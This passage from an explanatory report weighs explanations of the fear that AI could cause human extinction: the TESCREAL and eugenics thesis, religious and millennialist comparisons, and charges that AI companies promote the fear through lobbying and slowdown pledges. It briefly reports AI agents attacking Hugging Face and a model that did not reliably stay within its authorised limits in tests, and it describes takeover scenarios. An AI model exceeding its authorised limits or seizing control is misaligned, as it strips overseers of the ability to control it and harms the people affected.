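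*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises the two-stage history behind the claim about eugenics. First, Francis Galton and his followers wanted to improve the population by controlling who had children. Then, from the 1990s, advances in genetic engineering made it seem possible for parents or doctors to change people within a single generation. Transhumanism connects the two stages, because Julian Huxley, a biologist and prominent eugenicist, popularised the word in 1957. Gebru expected the link between eugenics and AGI to be faint until she read the work of Ben Goertzel, a cosmist who co-edited the first book on AGI and hoped to create minds that would no longer be human.

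*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, goes further and says the eugenicists' racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. As evidence, Gebru and Torres point to the community's interest in IQ and to leading longtermists who have cited Charles Murray, known for his claims about race and intelligence.

They also explain how one movement can produce both hope and terror. Torres told Tribune, in *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), that superintelligence either makes people immortal and ends suffering, or becomes too clever to control and perhaps destroys everyone. Both outcomes require a machine powerful enough to remake the world. Konstantinou writes in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans* that the young Yudkowsky was "on the side of the machines". When he changed sides, he stopped expecting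 the machine to be kind but still believed in its power.

Longtermism makes preventing extinction seem even more important by counting the people who could live in the future. Torres cites an estimate that 10<sup>58</sup> people could live in the accessible universe. If that is right, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10<sup>40</sup> would save 10<sup>18</sup> future lives on average, more than a hundred million times the number of people alive today. Gebru remembers someone making this kind of argument to her over a decade ago, after an effective altruism conference where Peter Thiel had given the keynote.

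### Opponents in the same bundle

In the most detailed reply, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as though they held them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle other galaxies. The label also covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delaying it causes deaths.

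Torres replies in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) that family disputes can be vicious even when the relatives agree about nearly everything else. Brennan partly agrees, saying that Lutherans most hate a different kind of Lutheran. In the essay, Brennan also grants that Yudkowsky and Andreessen have beliefs in common, just as Republicans and Democrats would seem to a medieval peasant to have much in common. By Brennan's account, both men assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will largely determine the future and that intelligent life should spread to the stars.

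Brennan's objection works against using TESCREAL to explain the extinction claim. If Andreessen and Yudkowsky share an ideology, it can't explain why Yudkowsky is afraid and Andreessen is dismissive. The problem is worse in Torres's later encyclopedia entry, *TESCREAL*. Its summary says the movement's vision requires humanity to build AGI "as quickly as possible", under its makers' control, but Yudkowsky campaigns against building it at all. But Gebru and Torres's history is better at explaining why anyone founded a company to build AGI, which is their paper's main question.

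The longtermist arithmetic is also less important to the fear than they suggest. With about 8 billion people alive, Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent means at least 800 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. Anyone who accepts that estimate can be alarmed without a theory about people not yet born, while someone who puts the risk at one in a trillion will probably distrust any calculation that makes it decisive. Brennan adds that people worried about AI generally expect the danger soon, and that hardly anyone has reorganised their life around a one-in-a-billion chance.

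Transhumanism has roots in eugenics, but that ancestry reveals little about what people believe now. Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, also pioneered regression, which researchers now use to test whether algorithms discriminate. Samuel Butler had predicted that machines would rule the world twenty years before Galton coined the word. A more relevant inheritance may be the idea that intelligence is a single quantity, that more of it is better and that whoever has the most should expect to be in charge. Anyone who thinks about people this way will find superintelligence easy to imagine. But the extinction claim requires only a machine that is better than people at getting things done, whether or not a single number can measure that ability.

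Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, adopts Gebru and Torres's account and looks for its effects in 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Safety papers grew from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, only 8 mentioned race. But the study put each paper in a single category and defined research on discrimination as ethics, so a paper mainly about racial bias could not count as safety. The result confirms that separate fields study safety and discrimination, but it can't show that eugenics is the reason.

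Gebru and Torres have the most trouble explaining people who came to believe in the extinction risk from outside the movement. Gebru acknowledges that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio belonged to the TESCREAL bundle. She suggests that Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Bengio's conversations with Max Tegmark brought them closer to it, and she wonders whether scientists are drawn to the idea of extinction risk because they want to feel important. But Torres recalls that people in the movement once struggled to convince Hinton and Bengio that superintelligence mattered. If the two men resisted for years and changed their minds only when the technology improved, then that improvement is a more likely cause of their change of mind than the ideology.

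Some writers have stretched the thesis further. Wallens (2026), in *The End of the World As We (Don't) Know It*, applies it to people who have resigned from AI companies with warnings, while granting that their individual motives may vary. By the autumn of 2026, Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz were also worried about superintelligence, and it would be difficult to describe either of them as a cosmist.

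### An apocalypse without God

The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) also connects AI's promoters with eugenics, but through religion rather than ancestry. In 1904 Galton wrote that eugenics should become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future". He wanted science to guide people in politics and sex, as churches had. A secular religion in this sense has no god, but it includes beliefs about where the world is going and what people must do about it.

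Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology at Knox College, compared writers on AI such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers in a 2008 article and a 2010 book, both called *Apocalyptic AI*. The ancient writers felt trapped in a corrupt world and expected God to replace it with a perfect one, where the faithful would have glorious new bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil felt trapped in bodies that wear out and expected machines to give human minds a better home. Geraci told Broadband Breakfast's *AI Apocalypse?* that they had swapped God for "cosmic science laws" and kept the glorious future.

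Geraci's parallels are close, but they mostly concern hope. Moravec thought that robots would eventually replace humans and regarded them fondly as our "mind children". The anthropologist Beth Singler spent time with transhumanists online and at their events, and in a 2019 article in the journal *Zygon* she described both hope and despair among people who expected superintelligence. She has also written about Roko's basilisk as "implicit religion", meaning a commitment that works like a religious one although the people who hold it call it secular. The humanist chaplain Greg Epstein makes a similar point more bluntly in The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, calling the basilisk "AI hell". The basilisk is a poor example of the community's beliefs, however, because hardly anyone believed in it.

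People inside the field have known about the comparison since at least 2008. That year Bostrom co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which included two chapters by Yudkowsky and one by the sociologist James Hughes, himself a transhumanist. Hughes warned that millennial habits of thought can distort how people judge technological dangers.

Millennialism is the expectation that the present world will soon end and a transformed one will replace it. In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Ruby Thelot (2026) divides a typical millennialist story into six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a moment when humanity's survival is in doubt, a rescue and a paradise. In the AI version, bodies are frail, technology is expected to free us from them, people lose their jobs, a misaligned machine threatens everyone, researchers solve the problem just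 in time, and an age of abundance begins. Thelot concludes that these prophecies are no different from earlier ones and that policymakers should worry about them less.

This template is too broad. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is scientists who work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. Asteroids do hit the Earth, and in a 2022 test NASA changed an asteroid's path by crashing a spacecraft into it. A story can therefore have several of the six stages and still describe a real danger and a sensible response.

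### Four features, checked against the record

Scholars look for several features in a millennial movement, including belief in an imminent end and a complete transformation, a chosen few who understand what is happening, and shared ritual. Some of these features fit the people who make the extinction claim better than others.

Many people who believe AI could cause human extinction expect it soon. Jacob Coxon spoke of the end of the decade, and Hubinger of the next ten years. In 2017 Yudkowsky bet the economist Bryan Caplan that unaligned AI would end the world by the start of 2030. Caplan paid him $100 at once, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if it has not. Others give no date or allow many decades, as Bostrom did in *Superintelligence*.

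The predicted transformation is certainly total. Brennan says many safety advocates think AI will be able either to kill everyone or to let people live as "immortal superbeings". But a traditional apocalypse spares the faithful, whereas AI would kill believers and nonbelievers alike. The belief in AI extinction is closer to what the folklorist Daniel Wojcik calls avertive apocalypticism, in which people think they can still prevent the catastrophe by acting correctly. Some UFO groups hold beliefs of this type, but so do campaigners for nuclear disarmament.

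The idea of a chosen few fits the AI companies better than it fits those in the movement who criticize them. Torres sees "a kind of Messianism" in people who talk about saving humanity, and Gebru says they cast themselves both as builders of the good machine and as guardians against the bad one. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each decided that careful people like themselves ought to build the technology before somebody else did. Yudkowsky, by contrast, says that "only law can prevent extinction", which makes legislators responsible for the rescue.

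The rationalist community has plenty of ritual. Raymond Arnold, a web developer who was brought up partly Catholic, invented Secular Solstice in 2011 and tried it out on 19 friends in a New York apartment. Groups in several countries now celebrate it. On 6 December 2025, nearly 500 people filled a theatre in Berkeley, according to Religion News Service's *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists grapple with AI doomsday*. The guest list included researchers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A live band and a choir of 28 performed, and the organisers dimmed the chandeliers a little after each sombre song or speech. At the darkest point, Arnold sat on the edge of the stage and told the audience, "I don't think we're gonna make it." He thought this might be the last Solstice. According to Duncan's *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026), Arnold put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 50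 per cent.

The lights came up again as the songs became more defiant, and the evening ended with a song in which people outlive the sun. Arnold has seriously called himself a "village priest", which makes the comparison with a church easy for critics. However, the participants did not all hold the same beliefs. Anna Tchetchetkine, who co-directs the choir and works in policy at Google, said she was less pessimistic than Arnold but found his fears plausible. Yudkowsky also spoke, saying that "going insane because the world is ending is a skill issue".

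Arnold collected feedback afterwards, and a small minority said the event had annoyed or alienated them. He wrote that it had been important to focus on AI pessimism once, but that making it the usual theme would probably be unhealthy. His response is some evidence against the comparison to a doomsday cult, because a cult leader would be unlikely to ask followers for feedback and then decide to talk less about doom.

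The Solstice is also weak evidence about how the belief spread. Arnold created it for humanists and skeptics, and didn't devote it to extinction until fourteen years later. Most people in the hall had presumably heard the argument long before they attended. Singing together may help them stay committed or cope with what they already believe, but a gathering of 500 people in Berkeley can't explain why senators and voters became worried nine months later.

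Some insiders see the resemblance themselves. Avital Balwit, Dario Amodei's chief of staff at Anthropic, writes in *Searching for God in Silicon Valley* (2026) that a community of materialists has ended up inside something with "many of the working parts of a faith". She adds that nobody she has met means the local joke about "building God" literally. According to Christianity Today, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has described much enthusiasm for AGI as "misplaced religious impulses". His remark, like Geraci's book, is about hope for AI rather than fear of extinction.

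Critics sometimes quote religious-sounding remarks out of context. Arc's *The Deep Spiritual History of AI* lists Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, among those who have said that AI is "about creating God", but Mensch was mocking other people's talk of AGI. He added that, as a strong atheist, he didn't believe in AGI either.

### Climate, nuclear weapons and changing one's mind

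Believers can reply that any movement facing a grave danger will look somewhat religious. TIME's *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* (2026) makes a similar point about politics, saying that the socialist Zohran Mamdani and Stephen Miller, an architect of the American immigration crackdown, each have an eschatology, meaning a view of where things are headed and what people therefore owe the present. Scientists worried about nuclear weapons have set a Doomsday Clock since 1947, and in 2019 about a hundred people walked up a mountain in Iceland to hold a funeral for a glacier. The AI safety researcher Robert Miles read the Berkeley audience an adaptation of C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay about living under the threat of the atomic bomb.

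This reply works because nuclear weapons and melting glaciers exist, and having a clock, a funeral or a choir doesn't prove that the people involved are imagining things. But a belief of any kind becomes harder to give up when someone's friends, job and winter holiday all depend on it, and the reply doesn't address that worry.

To judge whether the belief is an ideology or a religion, it is more useful to look at whether people revise it when the evidence changes than at whether they sing about it. Believers point out that they publish probabilities and update them. In 2022 Ajeya Cotra moved the date in her forecast from about 2050 to about 2040 because language models had improved faster than she expected. Yudkowsky had made a much larger change when he stopped trying to hasten superintelligence.

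Changing a date doesn't by itself distinguish a forecast from a prophecy. William Miller, a Baptist preacher in New York State, expected Christ to return by March 1844, and his followers moved the date to 22 October only because the first one had passed. Cotra changed hers decades before it fell due and explained what had persuaded her. Her forecast is therefore unlike Miller's, though not necessarily accurate. Many people who quote a p(doom) never explain how they arrived at it or what would lower it.

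### The charge from the right

On 16 September 2026, eight days after Coxon resigned, Shyam Sankar told Fox News that the fear of AI was "a religion, a cult-like belief, a doomsday cult". Sankar is chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to armies and companies. He said effective altruism dominated the AI laboratories, and that its followers had predicted the end of humanity since the early 2000s with "no rooting in a technical reality". Townhall (2026), a conservative site, quoted him approvingly and warned against turning speculative fiction into a "permanent regulatory empire".

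Sankar, Gebru and Torres all think a secular faith has captured the AI laboratories and that its followers want to build a machine god. But Sankar wants Americans to use AI to create jobs and prosperity, whereas Gebru and Torres want engineers to give up AGI and build limited systems that people can test. Gebru complains that talk of extinction lets companies escape accountability for present harms, while Townhall fears it will bring too much regulation.

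Sankar is right that the Singularity Institute was warning about AI in the early 2000s, and that its early backer Thiel also co-founded Palantir. But his remark about technical reality was already out of date when he made it, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack gave people a technical reason to worry about losing control of AI, though it doesn't prove that AI will kill everyone. Palantir also has an obvious interest in selling AI as a practical tool.

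Others use the word "cult" to suggest that the belief leads to violence. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had cited Yudkowsky's influence. His parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. Andreessen blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" the same day, although Yudkowsky and nearly everyone else in AI safety condemned the attack. Critics also cite the Zizians, a small group that broke with the rationalist community. Duncan writes that its members "have been linked to six deaths". Such violence is a reason to watch how people in the movement treat one another, but it is too rare to explain why anyone believes AI could cause human extinction.

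### Engineers who see themselves in the machine

In BuzzFeed News in December 2017, Chiang explained the belief through capitalism rather than religion or eugenics. He started from an example that Elon Musk had used, in which an AI built to pick strawberries improves itself until it has covered the world in strawberry fields. Chiang noticed that this machine does what every technology start-up would like to do, which is to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors until it has a monopoly. When Silicon Valley tries to imagine superintelligence, he wrote, it comes up with "no-holds-barred capitalism".

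He thought the strawberry picker lacked insight, the ability to step back from a goal and ask whether it still makes sense. People have this ability, but companies often reward employees for not using it. In his view, executives therefore see ruthless, single-minded intelligence every day and wrongly assume that all intelligence works that way.

The history doesn't support this explanation of where the fear began. Butler was farming sheep when he wrote about machines taking over, and Turing and Wiener were mathematicians. Ruthless businessmen also aren't reliably afraid of AI. Mark Zuckerberg ran one of the most aggressive companies in the world, and in July 2017 he called people who drummed up doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". Chiang could answer that Zuckerberg lacked the insight to recognise himself, but then both fear and the absence of fear would count as evidence for the theory.

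Pinker thinks people are projecting onto AI a human drive to dominate that is older than capitalism. In a 2015 essay for the website Edge, he wrote that stories of AI taking over impose a "parochial alpha-male psychology" on the idea of intelligence. He argued that humans are both intelligent and keen to dominate because they evolved by competing with one another. Engineers design machines, so a machine could be extremely good at solving problems without wanting to dominate anyone. Pinker found it telling that people who predicted an AI takeover rarely imagined AI developing along female lines.

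This is a fair criticism of Skynet and of Čapek's robots. It doesn't apply to Bostrom's argument, which, like Pinker's, separates intelligence from goals and doesn't depend on a wish to dominate. Pinker's better objection, in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, is about how carefully companies will behave. He doubts that engineers clever enough to build such a machine would be foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it first.

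Neither writer offers evidence that believers project more than other people do. But Chiang's comparison can also support the fear he was trying to explain away. Wiener made the same comparison in 1950, calling armies and corporations "machines of flesh and blood" and warning that they are as dangerous as metal ones to people who ask them the wrong questions. If a company full of people with consciences can pursue growth at everyone else's expense, a machine without a conscience might do worse. A company that behaves as Chiang describes is also unlikely to stop for the careful testing that Pinker expects.

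## The view that the AI industry promotes the fear for its own ends

A company that pursues growth at everyone else's expense might also profit from frightening people. On 12 September 2026, four days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to Huxiu's Chinese commentary *五个男人的一台“AI末日”戏* (2026). He wanted companies to develop their most advanced models more slowly so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who compete with Amodei and have feuded with each other for years, endorsed the idea within hours. The Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* asked what the companies had to gain.

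Critics usually answer with several accusations at once. The Polish site Spider's Web calls apocalyptic talk a marketing strategy, a form of lobbying and a smokescreen, all in the same article. It is worth separating four claims, because each needs different evidence:

- The fear advertises the product, since a machine that could end the world must be very powerful. If so, companies should warn loudest when they need money, and the warnings shouldn't cost them much.
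- The fear leads to rules that keep rivals out. What companies ask legislators for is better evidence of this than what they tell the public.
- The fear draws attention away from harm that AI already does. People, newspapers and governments should then care less about those harms after hearing about extinction.
- The fear gives the companies' own staff the standing of experts. To check this, one would look at whom journalists and officials consult.

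None of these claims requires anyone to be lying.

### Andreessen's Baptists and bootleggers

Marc Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In June 2023, a week after the statement on extinction risk came out, he published *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), an essay of about 7,000 words.

His model comes from the economist Bruce Yandle, who wrote in 1983 about American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and this gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers supported the laws because they made money selling illegal alcohol to people who couldn't buy it legally.

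In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI may kill everyone. The bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if the government approved a few AI companies and shut out start-ups and open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use. He said on a podcast that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel", with rules so complicated that nobody could enter the business without "fleets of lawyers", according to Fortune (2023). He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and gives the example of the banking law that Congress passed in 2010 to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". He says those banks are now much larger.

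Andreessen accepts that the Baptists might be right and that their argument still needs an answer. His answer is that AI is code that people own and control, that it has no goals because it isn't alive, and that it won't come to life any more than a toaster will. This is a better reply to the films than to Bostrom's argument, which doesn't require the machine to be alive.

He also blurs his own distinction by adding that anyone who takes a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. The scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, followed one of the links behind this accusation and found that it led to Stanford researchers who had reported benefits of AI as well as dangers.

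Andreessen is open to the same charge of self-interest. His firm registered to lobby for the first time in the third quarter of 2023 and spent $120,000 on lobbying, partly about AI, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). That December it led a large investment in Mistral, a French start-up that was known for giving away its models and had much to lose from rules on open-source AI.

### Philip Ball's version

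In his Prospect essay, Philip Ball argues that technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions ordinary people can't understand, which he considers a bigger gain for the industry than favourable rules. In this myth, the danger of AI is further proof of their genius. He thinks AI's promoters and its doomers differ less than people usually assume, because both proclaim how powerful it is.

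Ball argues that AI can do harm without being capable of eliminating humanity. His examples are stolen creative work, data centres that use a lot of power, lost jobs, disinformation and possibly help with biological weapons. He quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London and fears that people who write rules around a "future fantasy" will neglect the technology that already exists.

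Ball also suspects that the executives have come to believe their own myth. This is plausible, but it makes their sincerity useless as evidence, because an executive who had fallen for the myth would write the same private emails as one persuaded by the evidence. That leaves the companies' actions and the effects of their warnings to judge by.

### Does fear sell AI?

The timing of the 2026 warnings is the best evidence that the AI industry promotes the fear for its own ends. *'개발 속도 조절' 주장하지만 속셈은 복잡한 美 AI기업들*, by the South Korean reporter 정 (2026), reports that Anthropic was aiming to sell shares to the public before the end of the year. OpenAI said it would put off its own share sale until 2027 for safety reasons, but the *New York Times* had reported in June that the company was considering a delay because of its valuation. Safety therefore looks like a flattering explanation for a decision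 OpenAI might have made anyway. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the leading companies were building "a wall or a moat" and using safety as the reason.

The longer record fits poorly with the claim that the warnings are advertising. Shane Legg and Altman gave theirs before their companies had anything to sell, and Altman became more cheerful as OpenAI grew. In September 2024, while OpenAI was raising money, he published an essay, "The Intelligence Age", that promised prosperity and did not mention extinction. Nine days later OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion.

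The largest technology companies have hardly used the fear. In 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the *New Yorker* that AI was no different from a microwave oven. Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". A defender of the claim that the fear is advertising could reply that Microsoft and Nvidia sell things customers already want, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic need investors to believe in something far bigger than a chatbot. This reply is reasonable, but it limits the claim to a few companies.

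Warning people about AI can also hurt a company's business. In June 2026 the American government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). A company that keeps telling officials its technology is dangerous has to expect them to sometimes act on the warnings. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* reported that the pledges to slow down also unsettled some start-ups that depend on the companies' models. Investors can ignore the risk of extinction, because extinction would make all their other investments worthless too, but they can't ignore a government order that stops a launch.

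At first the pledges contained very little. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out on 16 September that no company had named a model it would delay. Vice President Vance thought the requests for regulation looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Anthropic's promises in particular were open to doubt, because in February it had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

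The companies soon took more definite action. By 25 September OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic delayed training at the end of November.

These decisions are better evidence of sincerity than an essay is, though they may have cost the companies less than they seem to. Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, said in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that most business customers "aren't even using the state-of-the-art models", while training new ones costs billions of dollars. A company can therefore save money by slowing down and selling what it already has, especially if its rivals slow down too. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI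 also had an ordinary commercial reason not to release a model that might exceed its authority. The delays suggest that executives took the danger of further incidents seriously, but they are weaker evidence of what the executives think about extinction.

### What the companies asked legislators for

If Andreessen is right, the leading companies would be expected to support strict rules that smaller ones can't afford. California's SB 1047 was a nearly ideal test of this, because it mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and so would have applied directly to the leaders and to almost no start-ups. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it, arguing that it would discourage companies from releasing the open models that start-ups build on.

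OpenAI has often asked for more regulation in public than in private. In May 2023 Altman urged the Senate to create an agency that would license powerful AI systems. A month later *TIME* reported that in 2022 OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose AI as inherently high-risk. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that the American government relax regulation in return for the industry's cooperation, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026).

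Anthropic took a different side that spring and lobbied members of Congress against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*). This angered White House officials, who came to see the company as an obstacle. Anthropic might still gain from state laws that required its competitors to do what it already did, but a company seeking favours from the government would normally avoid a fight with the White House.

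All of them now spend far more on lobbying. Nvidia declared $2.15 million for July to September 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Anthropic declared at least $50,000 in the same quarter of 2023. The companies use different accounting methods, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. Exame also warns that a company may support or oppose a bill it lists in its filing.

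One of OpenAI's lobbying requests shows how hard it can be to infer a motive. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* reports that the company sought antitrust protection so that competitors could share information. Companies that sincerely wanted a slowdown would need this protection, because rivals who agree to slow down together may break competition law, but companies that wanted to form a cartel would also ask for it.

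Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests advanced models, complained to the Associated Press that the companies were proposing to set their own terms for audits and choose their own evaluators. He said they weren't asking for more oversight from the center. On 29 September executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, Meta and xAI signed an agreement at the White House that promised internal controls, supervision by company boards and outside audits. The agreement is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

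This record looks more like an industry that wants to supervise itself than like the cartel Andreessen describes. Some of the people most afraid of AI agree. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety and advised Coxon before he resigned, told the Associated Press that the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the public's demand for action. He thinks the danger is real and that the companies are using their warnings to avoid doing enough about it.

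### Do doomsday headlines crowd out other harms?

Researchers who study bias and other existing harms have complained for years that talk of extinction takes attention from their work. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects their complaints that the subject distracts regulators, academics and funders, and that it appeals to privileged people because they are unlikely to suffer from AI unless everyone else does first. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that people were discussing existential risk again while armies were already using AI to kill.

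A *Nature* editorial made a similar complaint in June 2023, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Huw Price, the philosopher who co-founded Cambridge's centre for existential risk, replied in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it needs to be to deserve serious attention. His argument gives a reason to discuss extinction, but it doesn't settle whether the discussion draws attention away from other subjects.

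The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which made it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read five about harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers made these texts by having ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely the outcomes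 were and how much they would matter.

The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about catastrophe also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms. In every group of the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

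One contrary result came from the second experiment, where the catastrophic headlines lowered ratings of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. It did not appear in the third and largest experiment, so it was probably due to chance, though a small distraction effect remains possible.

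The experiments are good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people indifferent to biased software. They tell us much less about institutions, because participants could rate every danger highly, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and Senate committees have limited time for hearings. Participants also gave their ratings straight after reading, so the results can't show what months of coverage would do. Hoes was cautious in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks did not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

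Governments have sometimes dealt with both extreme risks and present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests and told agencies to act against discrimination by algorithms. But in February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Critics had feared this kind of narrowing, though the extinction claim may not have caused it, since ministers gave the institute's priorities as crime and national security rather than human extinction.

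Research on the press is thinner. Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins studied British headlines about AI from early 2023, and Hoes and Gilardi cite their work as evidence that alarmist coverage often involves extinction. This shows that such stories were common, but it doesn't show that they replaced others. A better test would be to count the stories each outlet ran about bias, jobs and surveillance before and after a burst of extinction coverage, such as the one in September 2026.

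Talk of extinction may not be a very good way to distract people from harms such as lost jobs. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and argued that warnings of extinction had failed to mobilise the public. People were more concerned when the messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health. The researchers work for groups that want the public to demand AI regulation, so they had good reason to look for the message that worked.

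### Who counts as an expert

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a prominent critic of claims about AI, complains in *Prospect* that journalists are amazed by whatever industry insiders tell them, hopeful or terrifying, and put critics in a "sceptics box". Ball gives an example from the BBC's *Newsnight*. When Geoffrey Hinton told the presenter that Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance of extinction was "not unreasonable", she replied, "Wow. Oh my god."

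Some evidence for Bender's complaint dates from before the extinction claim became news. In 2018 researchers at the Reuters Institute in Oxford examined 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets. Nearly 60 per cent were about the industry's products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources journalists cited came from the industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Reporters already relied heavily on companies when the news was mostly cheerful, so the fear of extinction can't have created the habit.

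Insiders know things that outsiders don't. Hubinger, for example, could tell the public that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. But an estimate of the chance of extinction also depends on how governments would respond, how easily a machine could get weapons or factories, and how societies cope with disasters. Training language models doesn't make someone an expert on these subjects, so Bender's request for many kinds of expertise is sensible even to someone who takes the risk seriously.

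The companies may not have wanted their staff to have this authority. OpenAI used to make departing employees sign an agreement not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and OpenAI dropped the practice in May 2024 after *Vox* reported it. A company hoping to profit from its employees' warnings would have had little reason to pressure them into silence. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known people warning of extinction, also owe their standing to their research and not to an AI company's publicity. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, and Bengio built his career at the University of Montreal.

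### The people who profit from reassurance

Accusing someone of having a motive is easy in this debate, because everyone has one. Huxiu goes through the interests of five men who took public positions in September 2026:

| Person | Position | Interest, according to Huxiu |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Slow down | A reputation for safety could raise the company's value before it sells shares. |
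| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Slow down | The company is losing money, and safety is a good reason to postpone its share sale. |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Slow down | His company is behind and would have time to catch up. |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Don't slow down | He sells the chips that AI companies need in order to grow. |
| Donald Trump | The danger is a hoax | He fears losing ground to China, and voters blame data centres for their electricity bills. |

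According to the commentary, the whole argument is about money and politics. But if a self-interested motive can be found for every position, finding one can't show which position is wrong.

The people who call the risk a fantasy are also well funded. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Anthropic gave $20 million the following February to a group that supports stricter rules. Brendan Steinhauser, who campaigns for AI safety, exaggerated when he told Infobae that all the money was on the side of no regulation, but Anthropic's gift was less than a fifth of what Leading the Future started with.

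Brockman, OpenAI's president, was paying to elect politicians who would regulate less. That is hard to reconcile with the view that OpenAI spreads fear to attract regulation, and also with the view that its warnings prove its good intentions.

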